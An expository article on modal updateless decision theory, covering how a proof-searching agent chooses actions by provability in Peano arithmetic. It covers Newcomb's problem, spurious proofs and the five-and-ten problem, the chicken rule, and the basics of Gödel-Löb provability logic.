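# Modal updateless decision theory: choosing actions by provability in arithmetic

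## Agents that reason about a world containing themselves

Modal updateless decision theory (modal UDT) is a mathematical model of an agent that belongs to the world it reasons about. Decision theory studies which action an agent should take, given its beliefs and preferences. In modal UDT, the agent and its world are both formulas of logic, and the agent picks an action based on what the standard axioms of arithmetic prove about the results of each one. The programmer Vladimir Slepnev proposed this form of the theory, according to Benja Fallenstein's *A primer on provability logic*. Most of the results about it date from 2014 and 2015 and come from researchers in and around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. Nobody could run the agent as software, because it relies on an idealised device that answers questions about provability. The theory is useful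 as a proposal for a precise definition of choosing well when the chooser is a program inside the world.

Most theories of rational choice place the agent outside the world it reasons about. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of AIXI, an idealised learning agent. Under some assumptions AIXI does reasonably well in every computable environment, but AIXI is itself uncomputable, so none of those environments could contain it. *Embedded Agency* calls such agents "dualistic" because they are separate from their environment and interact with it only through fixed inputs and outputs. An actual program, by contrast, runs on hardware that is part of the world, other programs can read its code, and copies of it may be running elsewhere.

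Choice is hard to describe for an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. A deterministic program in a deterministic world may have several actions to choose from, but its own code rules out all but one. To choose well, it must still compare them. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) ask how to construct the alternative world in which a deterministic part does something it doesn't do. They say this requires a theory of counterfactual reasoning, and that nobody yet has a satisfactory one. Claims about what would follow if an algorithm gave an output other than its real one are called logical counterfactuals, and modal UDT is an attempt to give them a meaning.

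### Newcomb's problem as a program

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick discussed in print in 1969. A reliable predictor sets out two boxes. One holds $1,000. The other holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the player to take that box alone, and nothing if the predictor expected the player to take both. Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) turns the story into a program U(), the universe, which calls a program A(), the agent:

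```
def U():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 1000000 if A() == 1 else 0
    return box2 if A() == 1 else box1 + box2

def A():
    # examine the source code of U() and A() by some method,
    # then return 1 (take only box2) or 2 (take both boxes)
```

The line that fills box2 calls A() to make the prediction. The last line calls A() again, and this call is the player's actual choice. Because A() is deterministic, both calls return the same value, so U() can return only $1,000,000 (if A() returns 1) or $1,000 (if A() returns 2). The other two payoffs, $1,001,000 and $0, would require the two calls to return different values. Below, A_i means "the agent takes action i" and U_j means "outcome j occurs", where outcome 1 is the best. Here A_1 is taking one box, A_2 is taking both, U_1 is getting $1,000,000 and U_2 is getting $1,000.

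Some philosophers hold that taking both boxes is still right. The essay *On Functional Decision Theory* defends this for a variant with transparent boxes, on the grounds that taking both guarantees $1,000 more than taking one, even though almost everyone who takes one gets a million. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose theory the essay criticises, would judge a pattern of behaviour by how well the agent fares with it. The program version uses their standard by construction, since the goal is only to find an A() that makes U() return the most. Any A() that returns 1 achieves this. But a program consisting of the single line "return 1" succeeds here by luck and would fail in a universe that rewards 2. Slepnev wanted one method that does well across many universes not known in advance, and such a method has to work out for itself what each action would lead to.

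### The meaning of "would"

The simplest reading of "if the agent took both boxes, it would get $1,000" is the ordinary "if … then" of logic, written A_2 → U_2. This implication is false only when A_2 is true and U_2 is false, which makes it too easy to satisfy. If the agent takes one box, A_2 is false and therefore implies every statement. In Slepnev's example, this reading makes it true that a different choice would have caused Santa to appear.

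An agent that believes only true statements can still choose badly. A comment under Slepnev's *What a reduction of "could" could look like* (2010) describes a world that pays 1000 for action 1 and 5 for anything else. The agent's source of beliefs gives 99% probability to the statements that action 1 implies a payoff of 1 and that action 2 implies a payoff of 5. The agent therefore takes action 2 and gets 5 instead of 1000. Both statements are now true, the first because the agent didn't take action 1.

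Probability does not obviously help. Evidential decision theory scores an action by the expected payoff conditional on taking it. But an agent with an accurate description of a deterministic world gives probability zero to every action it won't take, so probabilities conditional on those actions are undefined. Adding randomness creates a different problem. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that takes its best action only when cosmic rays hit it. Conditional on taking that action, the agent has been damaged and should pay to be reset, but the damage is no reason to avoid the action.

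Causal decision theory, the modern academic standard, evaluates an action by treating it as independent of its causes and holding everything causally upstream fixed. In Newcomb's problem this means fixing some probability p that box2 is full. Taking one box is then worth 1,000,000p dollars and taking both is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000, so taking both wins for every p. The calculation includes cases that U() cannot produce, in which the prediction differs from the choice even though both come from A(). Soares and Fallenstein raise the same objection to an agent that defects against an exact copy of itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They propose varying the output of the algorithm, rather than the action of one physical machine, along with everything that depends on the algorithm. That seems right for Newcomb's problem, but the hard part is still to specify what depends on the algorithm and how.

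### Self-reference without a regress

A() has to examine source code that includes its own. A program can contain a full description of itself without being infinitely long, using a trick called quining. An English version is the instruction: Write out this phrase, then write it again in quotation marks: "Write out this phrase, then write it again in quotation marks:". Anyone who follows it writes out the whole instruction, including the quoted part. In a program, the quoted part is a stored template, and the rest of the code inserts a copy of the template into the template to rebuild the program's full text.

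A() has the text of U(), but if it ran U() to find the output, U() would call A(), which would run U() again, and neither program would ever finish. So although U() can run A(), A() can only prove things about U() from its source code. Such proofs can still show what an action leads to. For example, if A() returns 1, then U() puts 1,000,000 in box2 and returns that amount. This argument proves A_1 → U_1 without using any facts about how A() works, and the same kind of argument proves A_2 → U_2.

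U() takes no input, so its code already determines what it returns. *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010) discusses how odd it is that the agent "controls" a quantity that doesn't take the agent's decision as input. The agent has to work out the dependence by reasoning. Soares and Fallenstein point out that this has a practical advantage, because nobody has to tell the agent where its copies are. Even if the predictor runs a rewritten copy of the agent under another name, a search through all proofs will find a proof that the copy returns whatever A() returns, if one exists.

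### Choosing a policy

"Updateless" refers to a separate idea from Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible observation. An updateless agent uses its beliefs from before any observation to pick the best policy, then follows it even if another action looks better after the observation. Dai illustrates this with counterfactual mugging, in which an agent with $100 faces a coin flip. On heads, it is asked to hand over the $100. On tails, a predictor pays it $10,000 if it would have handed over the money on heads. With a perfect predictor, the policy of paying leaves the agent with $0 or $10,100, an average of $5,050, while refusing leaves it with $100 either way. An agent that works out its best action only after seeing the coin keeps the $100 on heads, so it doesn't receive the $10,000 on tails.

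Dai's first version still chose the response to each observation separately, and LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* describes how that can go wrong. An agent sees a coin and picks $10 or $20, but gets nothing if it would have picked differently on the other side of the coin. Choosing each response by itself can leave it with $10. Choosing the whole policy at once gives $20. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the corrected rule as a formula for the expected utility of a policy f:

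EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) · utility(E)

The sum runs over the possible histories E of the world, and M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent's algorithm implements f. The difficulty of determining what would happen if the agent implemented f lies entirely in M. Dai left M to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" and called the handling of mathematical uncertainty an open problem. Modal UDT replaces M with proofs and uses no probabilities. Its agent also receives no observations, so choosing a policy is the same as choosing an action. In a problem with observations, each A_i can stand for an entire policy.

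### What arithmetic can and cannot prove

The proofs come from Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* presents them as seven axioms about zero, the successor of a number (the next one up), addition and multiplication, together with induction, the principle that a property holds of every number if it holds of 0 and holds of x + 1 whenever it holds of x. A proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. For example, 1 + 1 = 2 follows from the axioms x + 0 = x and x + S(y) = S(x + y), where S(x) is the successor of x. Since 1 is S(0), 1 + 1 is S(0) + S(0) = S(S(0) + 0) = S(S(0)), which is 2.

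PA describes only numbers, but numbers can encode texts, as they do in any computer. This encoding turns "this program returns 5" into a sentence about numbers. It does the same for "PA proves this sentence", which states that some number encodes a proof of the sentence. A_1, U_1 and claims about what is provable can therefore all be sentences of the same theory. In MIRI's *New report* (2015), Patrick LaVictoire traces MIRI's interest in logic to this kind of self-reference, which arises "when an algorithm considers its own output as part of the universe".

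A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence. For example, PA with the extra axiom 0 = 1 is inconsistent, because PA already proves that 0 and 1 differ. A theory is sound if everything it proves is true of the ordinary natural numbers. Soundness is a stronger condition than consistency. If a theory proves that an agent won't take action 1, and the agent takes it, the theory is unsound, but it is inconsistent only if it also proves that the agent does take action 1. Slepnev first wrote "inconsistent" where his argument only justified "unsound", and changed it when a reader objected.

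Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that no consistent theory containing enough arithmetic proves its own consistency. For PA, consistency is the sentence Con(PA), "no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1". The argument uses a sentence G for which PA proves that G is true exactly if PA does not prove G. If PA is consistent, it cannot prove G. PA can prove this implication itself, so it proves Con(PA) → G. If PA also proved Con(PA), it would prove G, which is impossible if PA is consistent.

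An agent that relies on PA can confirm that a sentence has a proof by exhibiting one, but it can never prove that an unwelcome sentence X has no proof. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so "PA does not prove X" implies Con(PA). PA cannot prove Con(PA), so it cannot prove "PA does not prove X" for any X.

The theorem also implies that the axioms of PA are true in structures other than the ordinary natural numbers. Any structure in which all the axioms are true is called a model of PA, and the ordinary natural numbers are the standard model. Since PA does not prove Con(PA), there is also a model in which Con(PA) is false. It contains the ordinary numbers followed by additional elements, one of which satisfies the formula for "encodes a proof of 0 = 1", although it encodes no proof that anyone could write down. PA with the added axiom "Con(PA) is false" is therefore consistent but unsound.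 PA proves exactly the sentences that are true in every model, so if it does not prove that the agent avoids action 2, the agent takes action 2 in some model, even if the agent is deterministic and actually takes a different action.

A computer can search for a proof of X by listing all PA proofs one after another, but if X has no proof, the search runs forever. The set-up therefore includes a provability oracle, an imaginary device that always answers correctly whether PA proves a given statement. It answers yes for 1 + 1 = 2 and no for 0 = 1. It also answers no for Con(PA) and, given that PA is sound, for the negation of Con(PA). Slepnev gives both agent and universe a halting oracle, which tells whether any given program ever stops, but his agent uses it only to check whether a search for a particular proof would stop. Soares and Fallenstein consider such an unrealistic device acceptable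 in a definition. The oracle also helps because the agent's action may depend on a no answer, which PA cannot in general prove the oracle will give. PA may therefore be unable to prove what the agent will do, even though the agent is deterministic.

Modal UDT interprets "action i would lead to outcome j" as "PA proves A_i → U_j". In Newcomb's problem, PA proves A_1 → U_1 (taking one box yields the million) and A_2 → U_2 (taking both boxes yields a worse outcome). An agent that first looks for an action that provably leads to the best outcome therefore takes one box. This makes the premise of A_2 → U_2 false, but the agent acts on A_1 → U_1, whose premise it makes true, so it gets the million if PA is sound. However, PA can also prove A_i → U_j just by proving that the agent will not take action i, and such a spurious proof gives no information about what the action would lead to.

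## Early proof-searching agents and the problem of spurious proofs

Modal UDT descends from a program that Slepnev described in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*. The program checks all proofs up to a fixed length and collects theorems of the form "if A() = a, then U() = u". It then returns the a paired with the largest u. In Newcomb's problem, the short proofs about each action lead it to take one box. The program needs no oracle and could run on an ordinary computer, although checking that many proofs would take impractically long.

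Spurious proofs don't mislead this program. Suppose the search found a proof that A() is not 2. A slightly longer proof would then show that A() = 2 implies any payoff, even a billion dollars. If that longer proof fits within the length limit, the largest payoff the search collects is one that the universe never pays. The program returns the matching action and doesn't get the money, so PA has proved a false statement about two programs that halt. PA can refute any such statement by tracing the runs, so PA would be inconsistent. If PA is consistent, then, every proof that the program avoids some action is too long for the search to use.

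The weak point is the length limit, which Slepnev calls a magic constant in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* because nothing in the universe's code determines how large it should be. But a search with no limit needs another stopping condition, such as having found one payoff for each action, and may then stop at a spurious proof before it reaches the informative one.

### The five-and-ten problem

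The standard example of a harmful spurious proof is the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and only the amount of money matters. *Embedded Agency* presents it with a pair of programs like these:

```
def U():
    return 10 if A() == 10 else 5

def A():
    # search for a proof of a sentence of the form
    #   "if A() == 5 then U() == x, and if A() == 10 then U() == y"
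    #   where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10
    # if the search finds one with x > y, return 5
    # otherwise return 10
```

If the search is long enough, the agent returns 5 instead of the expected 10. The obvious proof has x = 5 and y = 10, which gives the agent no reason to return 5. To see why it does so anyway, let P be the sentence "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0".

1. Suppose PA proves P. Then the search finds a proof with x greater than y, and A() returns 5.
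2. U() therefore returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. A() does not return 10, so the second half of P has a false premise, which makes it true as well.
4. So if PA proves P, then P is true. Steps 1 to 3 rely only on the code of the two programs, so PA can prove this implication too.
5. Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, states that if PA proves "if PA proves X, then X", PA also proves X. So PA does prove P, and the agent takes the $5.

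The agent avoids the $10 because of a proof that the $10 is worth nothing, and the proof is valid because the agent avoids the $10. No step contains an error and P is true, so the agent has no false belief that longer thinking could correct. *Embedded Agency* compares this with a person who is sure of taking the $10 and, when asked about taking the $5, answers "I'd have to be blind!" That prediction is absurd but harmless, because the person still takes the $10. The agent's absurd prediction is harmful because it is about the better option and leads the agent to reject it.

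Spurious proofs are harmful when they underrate an action, because the agent then never tries it. Overrating an action causes no comparable harm. If the agent takes an action because it has proved that doing so yields a high payoff, the proof's premise that the agent takes the action is true, and a sound theory guarantees the payoff. *Spurious Counterfactuals* therefore defines its subject as spuriously low evaluations of an action that are provable only because they are self-fulfilling.

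### Valid proofs that give bad advice

Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) credits Fallenstein with first noticing the problem. Fallenstein returned to it in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* (2013), for agents that take an action only after proving that it achieves a given goal. In Slepnev's example, the agent leaves the search to a separate program, Q, and checks the proof Q gives it. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Otherwise it works out the problem by its own means. Action 1 pays $5 and any other action pays $10.

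Let X be the sentence "if the agent takes action 1 it gets $5, and if it takes any other action it gets at most $5". Q lists all proofs until it finds one of X and hands that proof to the agent. If X has a proof, Q finds it, the agent takes action 1, and X is true. By Löb's theorem, X has a proof, so the agent gets $5. Although the agent accepts only correct proofs, Q can control what it does by choosing which correct proof to supply.

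Such a Q can arise by accident. The agent in *Embedded Agency* returns 5 when it finds a proof and 10 otherwise, which favors the $5. A less biased agent would look for any proof about each action's payoff and take the better action. Its choice depends on which proofs it finds first. If it starts with the shortest, it takes the $10, since the informative proofs are very short. But Slepnev points out that this changes if U() performs a long computation before paying the $10. The informative proof then has to trace that computation. The spurious proof doesn't need to, so it stays about as short as before. If the computation ends in a payoff of $0 instead, the same spurious proof leads the agent to the right action for a bad reason.

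Readers of Slepnev's halting-oracle post suggested ways to recognise spurious proofs, such as rejecting "if P then Q" when its shortest proof goes through "not P". Slepnev answered that he could change the formal system to make some proofs longer than others, so any guarantee would depend on details of the proof order that nobody knew how to reason about. Another idea was to give the agent a tiny chance of acting at random, so that no action is impossible. This works as intended only if all copies of the agent act at random together, which is unrealistic for two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma. *Embedded Agency* adds that uncertainty often doesn't remove the original problem. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can go through the same spurious reasoning within that 95%.

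### The chicken rule

The remedy in Slepnev's 2011 model is due to Vladimir Nesov, who had worked it out that April as a rule to immediately perform "any action that implies absurdity". When Slepnev later posted a thought experiment about agents with oracles, Nesov pointed out that the rule gave a much neater result there. Let S be a formal theory such as PA, and let an oracle report whether S proves a given sentence. The agent then follows three steps:

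1. If S proves A() ≠ a for some action a, return a.
2. For every action a, find a payoff u such that S proves "if A() = a, then U() = u". If some action has no such u, give up.
3. Return the action with the highest payoff found in step 2.

Slepnev calls the first step "playing chicken with the universe", and it is now known as the chicken rule. It tells the agent to take any action it has proved it won't take, in order to ensure that no such proof exists. If S proved A() ≠ a for some action a, step 1 would return an action that S had proved the agent does not take, so S would have proved a falsehood. Therefore, if S is sound, it proves no sentence of the form A() ≠ a, and the agent always gets past step 1.

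In Newcomb's problem, S proves the true payoff of each action from the code of U() alone. If S also proved a different payoff, say that A() = 1 implies $42, it could combine the two results for action 1 to prove that A() ≠ 1, because U() cannot return both amounts. A sound S never proves that, so step 2 finds exactly one payoff for each action, whatever order it searches in, and step 3 returns 1. The same argument gives $10 in the five-and-ten problem, and Slepnev notes that it carries over to the Prisoner's Dilemma between identical agents.

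Consistency alone is not enough for this argument. Suppose there are two actions and step 1 checks action 1 first. If S proves A() ≠ 1, the agent returns 1, and S can prove this by verifying the proof of A() ≠ 1. S then proves both A() = 1 and A() ≠ 1, so it is inconsistent. The same reasoning fails for action 2, because the agent returns 2 in step 1 only if S does not prove A() ≠ 1, and a consistent S cannot prove that about itself. Slepnev and a reader showed in the comments that a consistent S that proves its own inconsistency makes the agent take the second action it checks. PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent" is such a theory. It proves that every sentence has a proof, including A() ≠ 1, and therefore that the agent plays chicken and returns 1. It thus proves A() ≠ 2. The oracle correctly reports a proof of A() ≠ 2 and none of A() ≠ 1, so the agent returns 2 and, in Newcomb's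 problem, takes both boxes.

### Why the oracle matters

If a computable agent halts, it does so after finitely many steps, so PA can prove which action it takes. PA then also proves that the agent takes no other action. It follows that, for each of those other actions and any payoff, PA proves that if the agent takes the action, it gets that payoff. In a computable universe, these vacuous implications are therefore provable as well as true. Slepnev's 2010 program is safe from them only because a proof that traces its whole search is longer than the search allows.

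With the oracle, S cannot follow the agent's run in this way. The agent in Newcomb's problem reaches step 2 because the oracle has answered no twice, once for A() ≠ 1 and once for A() ≠ 2, and S cannot prove that either answer is no. S is therefore too weak to prove what the agent does, so it yields no spurious proofs. Assuming that S is sound, one can still prove what the agent does, and Slepnev suggests that ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, would suffice for this if S is PA.

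If S proves a payoff for every action, Slepnev's agent therefore takes the action that S proves to be best. If S doesn't prove a payoff for some action, the agent gives up. One reader proposed treating such an action as worth 0. Slepnev agreed that the change would work, but he was reluctant to call the result optimal. Universes with unprovable payoffs often come from games between different agents, and he had no good solution for those.

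The protection also depends on the agent reasoning about its own action. Soares and Fallenstein consider a proof search that recommends a choice for another program, one that always returns Low although Med and High would lead to better outcomes. PA proves that this program does not return Med, so it also proves that if the program returned Med, it would get the best outcome, which actually comes from High. The search may then recommend Med. An agent that found such a proof about itself could refute it by taking the action, but this program returns Low whatever the search recommends, so it never refutes the proof.

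### Which search orders are safe

The chicken rule is an odd thing to build into a definition of good choice, and one might hope to do without it. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with known search order*, examined what happens to agents that lack it. The five-and-ten argument moves from "there is a proof that taking the $10 yields $0" to "the agent finds this proof before any other about the $10". That step requires information about the order of the search. Without some such restriction, the same reasoning would also show that the agent takes the $10, and PA would contradict itself. Benson-Tilsen therefore makes the order explicit. His assumptions are:

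- The agent has finitely many actions, and PA is sound.
- The universe is "behavioral": any two agents that take the same action in it receive the same payoff.
- The universe is "transparent": if an action in fact leads to payoff u, PA proves that the agent's taking this action implies payoff u.
- The agent has an oracle for provability in PA and, for each action, a fixed list of the possible payoffs. It goes down the list and records the first payoff that PA proves to follow from the action.
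- The agent takes the action with the highest recorded payoff. If several tie, it takes the one with the highest number.

For each action, the agent can only record the true payoff or the first payoff on the list. If PA proves a wrong payoff for an action, it proves two different payoffs, so it proves that the agent won't take the action. It then proves every payoff for that action, and the agent records the first one on the list.

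The five-and-ten problem shows how much this matters. Suppose both lists run $0, $5, $10, and ties go to the $5 bill. If PA proved that the agent leaves the $10, the agent would record $0 for that bill and either $0 or $5 for the other, so it would take the $5, on the tie or outright, and leave the $10. PA can carry out this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it proves that the agent leaves the $10, and the agent takes the $5. If ties go to the $10 instead, the corresponding argument proves that the agent leaves the $5, and it takes the $10. The two agents differ only in how they break ties.

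Benson-Tilsen's theorem predicts the choice in general. Let action i have true payoff u_i, and let f_i be the first payoff on its list. Action k *dominates* action i if u_k and f_k both beat f_i, with ties going to the higher-numbered action. Then a proof that the agent avoids i would make it record f_i for i and prefer k, whether it records u_k or f_k for k. The agent takes the one action that dominates every action with a better true payoff and is not dominated by any action with a worse true payoff.

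Most search orders are therefore unsafe. If action i's list has the lowest first entry and some possible payoff is higher than that entry, another action k might have that payoff. Then k dominates i, and the agent will not take i even if i has a far higher payoff. Guaranteeing the best result without knowing the payoffs in advance requires every list to begin with an entry at least as high as any possible payoff. This entry can be the best possible outcome, if there is one, or a formal symbol ∞ that ranks above every number.

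Such a list has the same effect as the chicken rule. If PA proved that the agent avoids some action, the agent would record ∞ for that action and would then choose an action with a recorded ∞. PA would have proved something false, so no such proof exists, and the agent records the true payoff of every action. Modal UDT also tests the best outcome first, so its definition needs no separate chicken step.

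Benson-Tilsen later extended the result beyond agents that go down a list. The extended theorem covers any agent that chooses among finitely many actions and learns about its universe only by asking whether PA proves that a given action implies a given payoff. The agent must reach a decision for every pattern of answers compatible with the true payoffs. The universe must again be transparent, and it must finish running whenever the agent does. Possible payoffs have no upper limit. If such an agent does as well as possible in every universe that simply assigns a payoff to each action, it must check its actions one after another, take any action that PA proves it does not take, and otherwise take the one with the highest provable payoff. The order of the checks may depend on the payoffs it has already learned.

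In the simplest case, the agent would not take action a even if PA proved that it avoids a. Then PA can prove "if PA proves that the agent avoids a, the agent avoids a", so by Löb's theorem PA proves that the agent avoids a. The argument doesn't depend on the utility of a, so it holds even in a universe where a has higher utility than every other action. The full proof also covers agents whose response depends on what the oracle reports about other actions.

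Transparency is a strong assumption. It makes the uniqueness result more striking, because these very simple universes are enough to force an agent to use the chicken rule. But it rules out many universes that contain a second agent with its own oracle. PA cannot prove that this oracle will ever answer no, so PA may be unable to prove what the second agent does, or what any of the first agent's actions leads to.

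Benson-Tilsen did not consider the chicken rule a satisfactory solution. It seems to make an agent sabotage its own self-knowledge, and it is unclear whether the agent would keep the rule if it could edit its code. He took his theorem as "some small evidence" that agents which know every logical consequence of their beliefs cannot avoid this problem. He saw that as a reason to study agents that lack this knowledge and must assign probabilities to mathematical statements.

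A similar problem arises for agents that use probabilities. Scott Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017) concerns agents that take their probabilities from a simulated betting market. A trader in this market can bet that the action the agent doesn't take would turn out badly. Such bets are void when the agent takes the other action, so the trader never loses money and can make the same bet in every round. One attempted fix is to have the agent try each action occasionally. *Embedded Agency* suggests doing this with a rule much like the chicken rule, under which an agent that is too sure of its action takes a different one. The agent then learns what an action leads to when nobody could predict it, which may differ from what the action leads to as a habit. For example, an agent might go unpunished if it stole once, unpredictably, but it would not be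 hired as a security guard if it were predictably a thief.

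## Provability logic: the rules the method uses

In each argument about spurious proofs, we suppose that PA proves some sentence about the agent, work out what the agent then does, and apply Löb's theorem to the result. None of these arguments depends on the details of how numbers encode proofs. Gödel-Löb provability logic, or GL, is a small formal system for this kind of reasoning, with one symbol for "PA proves" and a few rules for using it. Modal UDT uses little else from arithmetic.

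### The language

GL formulas use variables such as p and q to stand for sentences, and combine them with "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→). As before, X → Y means the same as "not X, or Y". X ↔ Y means that X and Y imply each other. The symbol ⊤ stands for a fixed truth, such as 0 = 0, and ⊥ for a fixed falsehood, such as 0 = 1. The only new symbol is the box, where □X means "PA proves X". A box covers only the formula directly after it, so □p → p means "if PA proves p, then p".

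To translate a formula into arithmetic, one replaces each variable with a sentence of arithmetic and each box with "some number encodes a PA proof of …". If p is "1 + 1 = 3", then □p → p becomes "if PA proves that 1 + 1 = 3, then 1 + 1 = 3". A formula without variables has only one translation. For example, □⊥ becomes "PA proves 0 = 1", so ¬□⊥ is Con(PA). Boxes can be nested, as in □¬□⊥, which means "PA proves Con(PA)".

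### Two axioms and two rules

The axioms of GL include all tautologies, formulas that are true whatever the truth values of their parts, such as p ∨ ¬p. GL adds two more axioms, in which p and q can be any formulas, and two rules for deriving new theorems from old ones.

| In GL | For PA |
|---|---|
| Distribution: □(p → q) → (□p → □q) | PA proves: "If PA proves p → q and also proves p, then PA proves q." |
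| Löb's axiom: □(□p → p) → □p | PA proves: "If PA proves that □p implies p, then PA proves p." |
| Modus ponens: from X and X → Y, derive Y | If PA proves X and X → Y, then PA proves Y. |
| Necessitation: from X, derive □X | If PA proves X, then PA proves that PA proves X. |

Distribution holds because a proof of p → q followed by a proof of p needs only one more line to give q. Necessitation holds because a proof is a finite list that PA can verify line by line. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* traces these facts to three conditions that Löb formulated for "PA proves". His remaining condition is □p → □□p, which says that if PA proves p, then PA proves that it does. Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, list this as another axiom, but it follows from the others. Let C be short for p ∧ □p.

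1. If p is true, then □C → C is true as well, because □C implies □p, and p and □p together are C.
2. Necessitation and distribution turn this into □p → □(□C → C).
3. Löb's axiom gives □(□C → C) → □C.
4. C includes □p, so □C → □□p. Chaining the steps gives □p → □□p.

GL does not include p → □p, because necessitation applies only to theorems and a sentence such as Con(PA) can be true without being provable. GL also does not include □p → p, even though every instance of it is true if PA is sound. When p is ⊥, the rule becomes □⊥ → ⊥, which is equivalent to ¬□⊥, or Con(PA). If GL proved this, necessitation would give □(□⊥ → ⊥), Löb's axiom would give □⊥, and modus ponens would give ⊥. The box therefore differs from "it is known that", since logics of knowledge usually assume that if p is known, then p is true.

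An exercise in *Provability logic*, a page on the mathematical explanation site Arbital, uses these rules to derive □¬□p → □⊥. Since ⊥ → p is a tautology, necessitation and distribution give □⊥ → □p. The contrapositive is ¬□p → ¬□⊥, and applying necessitation and distribution again gives □¬□p → □¬□⊥. Since ¬□⊥ is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥, Löb's axiom gives □¬□⊥ → □⊥. Combining the last two implications gives the result, so PA can prove the earlier point that if PA is consistent, it never proves that a sentence is unprovable.

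### Löb's theorem

In box notation, Löb's theorem is that if PA proves □X → X, then PA proves X. Löb's axiom is the same theorem expressed within PA. The theorem grew out of a question the logician Leon Henkin asked in 1952, whether a sentence that asserts its own provability is provable. Löb's theorem implies that it is, but the theorem holds for every sentence X, not only self-referential ones. Since PA is sound, □X → X is true for every X, but PA proves it only for those X that PA also proves.

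Arbital's *Proof of Löb's theorem* introduces the proof with a sentence S that reads "if S is provable, then I am Santa Claus". If S is provable, and provable sentences are true, then S is true and the speaker is Santa Claus. This argument proves S, so S is provable, and the speaker is Santa Claus. The doubtful premise is that provable sentences are true. PA cannot assume this in general, but Löb's theorem concerns exactly those cases in which PA can prove the instance the argument needs.

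Suppose PA proves □X → X. The construction that gives Gödel's self-referring sentence G also gives a sentence B for which PA proves B ↔ (□B → X).

1. PA proves B → (□B → X). Necessitation and distribution give □B → □(□B → X), and distribution again gives □B → (□□B → □X).
2. PA also proves □B → □□B. With step 1, this gives □B → □X.
3. By assumption, PA proves □X → X, so it proves □B → X.
4. The sentence □B → X is equivalent to B, so PA proves B.
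5. By necessitation PA proves □B, and with step 3 it proves X.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where X is ⊥. Since □⊥ → ⊥ is Con(PA), Löb's theorem then implies that if PA proves its own consistency, it proves a contradiction. *Gödel II and Löb's theorem* also derives Löb's theorem from Gödel's. Suppose PA proves □X → X but not X. Then PA + ¬X is consistent, since a contradiction would amount to a proof of X. PA + ¬X proves ¬□X, because it has both ¬X and □X → X. But ¬□X means that PA + ¬X is consistent, so this consistent theory proves its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

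### What GL settles about arithmetic

GL is arithmetically sound, meaning that if GL proves a formula, PA proves all its translations. This follows from the table, since every axiom translates into theorems of PA and both rules lead from theorems to theorems. The converse is much harder to prove. Robert Solovay showed in 1976 that if PA proves every translation of a formula, then GL proves the formula. GL therefore includes every principle about PA's provability that this language can express and that PA proves under every translation.

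Solovay started from a formula that GL doesn't prove. Earlier work had shown that such a formula is false at the root of some finite tree, where □X is true at a point if X is true at every point above it. He constructed sentences of arithmetic that imitate the tree, so that PA cannot prove the corresponding translation of the formula. Becker and Sierra Miranda (2026), in *Solovay's Construction via Proof Search*, instead get their tree by treating the search for a GL proof as a game between a verifier and a refuter. If no proof exists, the refuter has a winning strategy, which is a finite tree, and they encode that tree in arithmetic. Saitou and Noguchi completed a computer-checked proof of Solovay's theorem, apparently the first, in April 2025 using the proof checker Lean.

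The two theorems let a reasoner move between GL and PA in whichever direction is easier. *A primer on provability logic* suggests arguing informally about what PA proves and concluding that GL proves the corresponding formula, with hardly any use of GL's axioms. The other direction is more useful for calculation, because a program can decide whether GL proves any given formula. No program can do this for PA and every sentence of arithmetic. Deciding whether GL proves a formula is PSPACE-complete in general, meaning it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, though possibly a great deal of time. Arbital notes that a fast algorithm exists for formulas without variables.

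If GL doesn't prove a formula with variables, PA fails to prove at least one of its translations but may prove others. For example, GL doesn't prove □p ∨ □¬p, so for some sentence p, PA cannot prove that either p or its negation is provable. PA can prove this if p is 1 + 1 = 2. A formula without variables has only one translation, which PA proves exactly when GL proves the formula. If every boxed formula counts as true, both axioms are true and both rules preserve truth, but ¬□⊥ is false. GL therefore doesn't prove ¬□⊥, and by Solovay's theorem PA doesn't prove its translation. Evaluation by levels, which a later section explains, extends this check to all formulas without variables.

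GL is simple partly because it lacks "for every" and "there is". Once a provability logic contains them, no list of axioms and rules generates exactly the formulas whose translations PA always proves. A method that stays within GL therefore needs finite lists of actions and outcomes, so that "some action" can become "action 1 or action 2 or action 3". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that GL is also the right logic for any other theory with a modest amount of arithmetic, provided that the theory never proves that a number with some mechanically checkable property exists when none does.

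### Swapping equivalent formulas

In ordinary logic, replacing part of a formula with something of the same truth value never changes the truth value of the whole, but inside a box it can. For example, ⊤ and ¬□⊥ are both true, the second because PA is consistent. But □⊤ is true and □¬□⊥ is false, since PA proves 0 = 0 and doesn't prove its own consistency.

For a safe swap, the equivalence must be provable as well as true. If φ(p) is any formula that contains p, and φ(q) is the same formula with q in its place, GL proves:

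(p ↔ q) ∧ □(p ↔ q) → (φ(p) ↔ φ(q))

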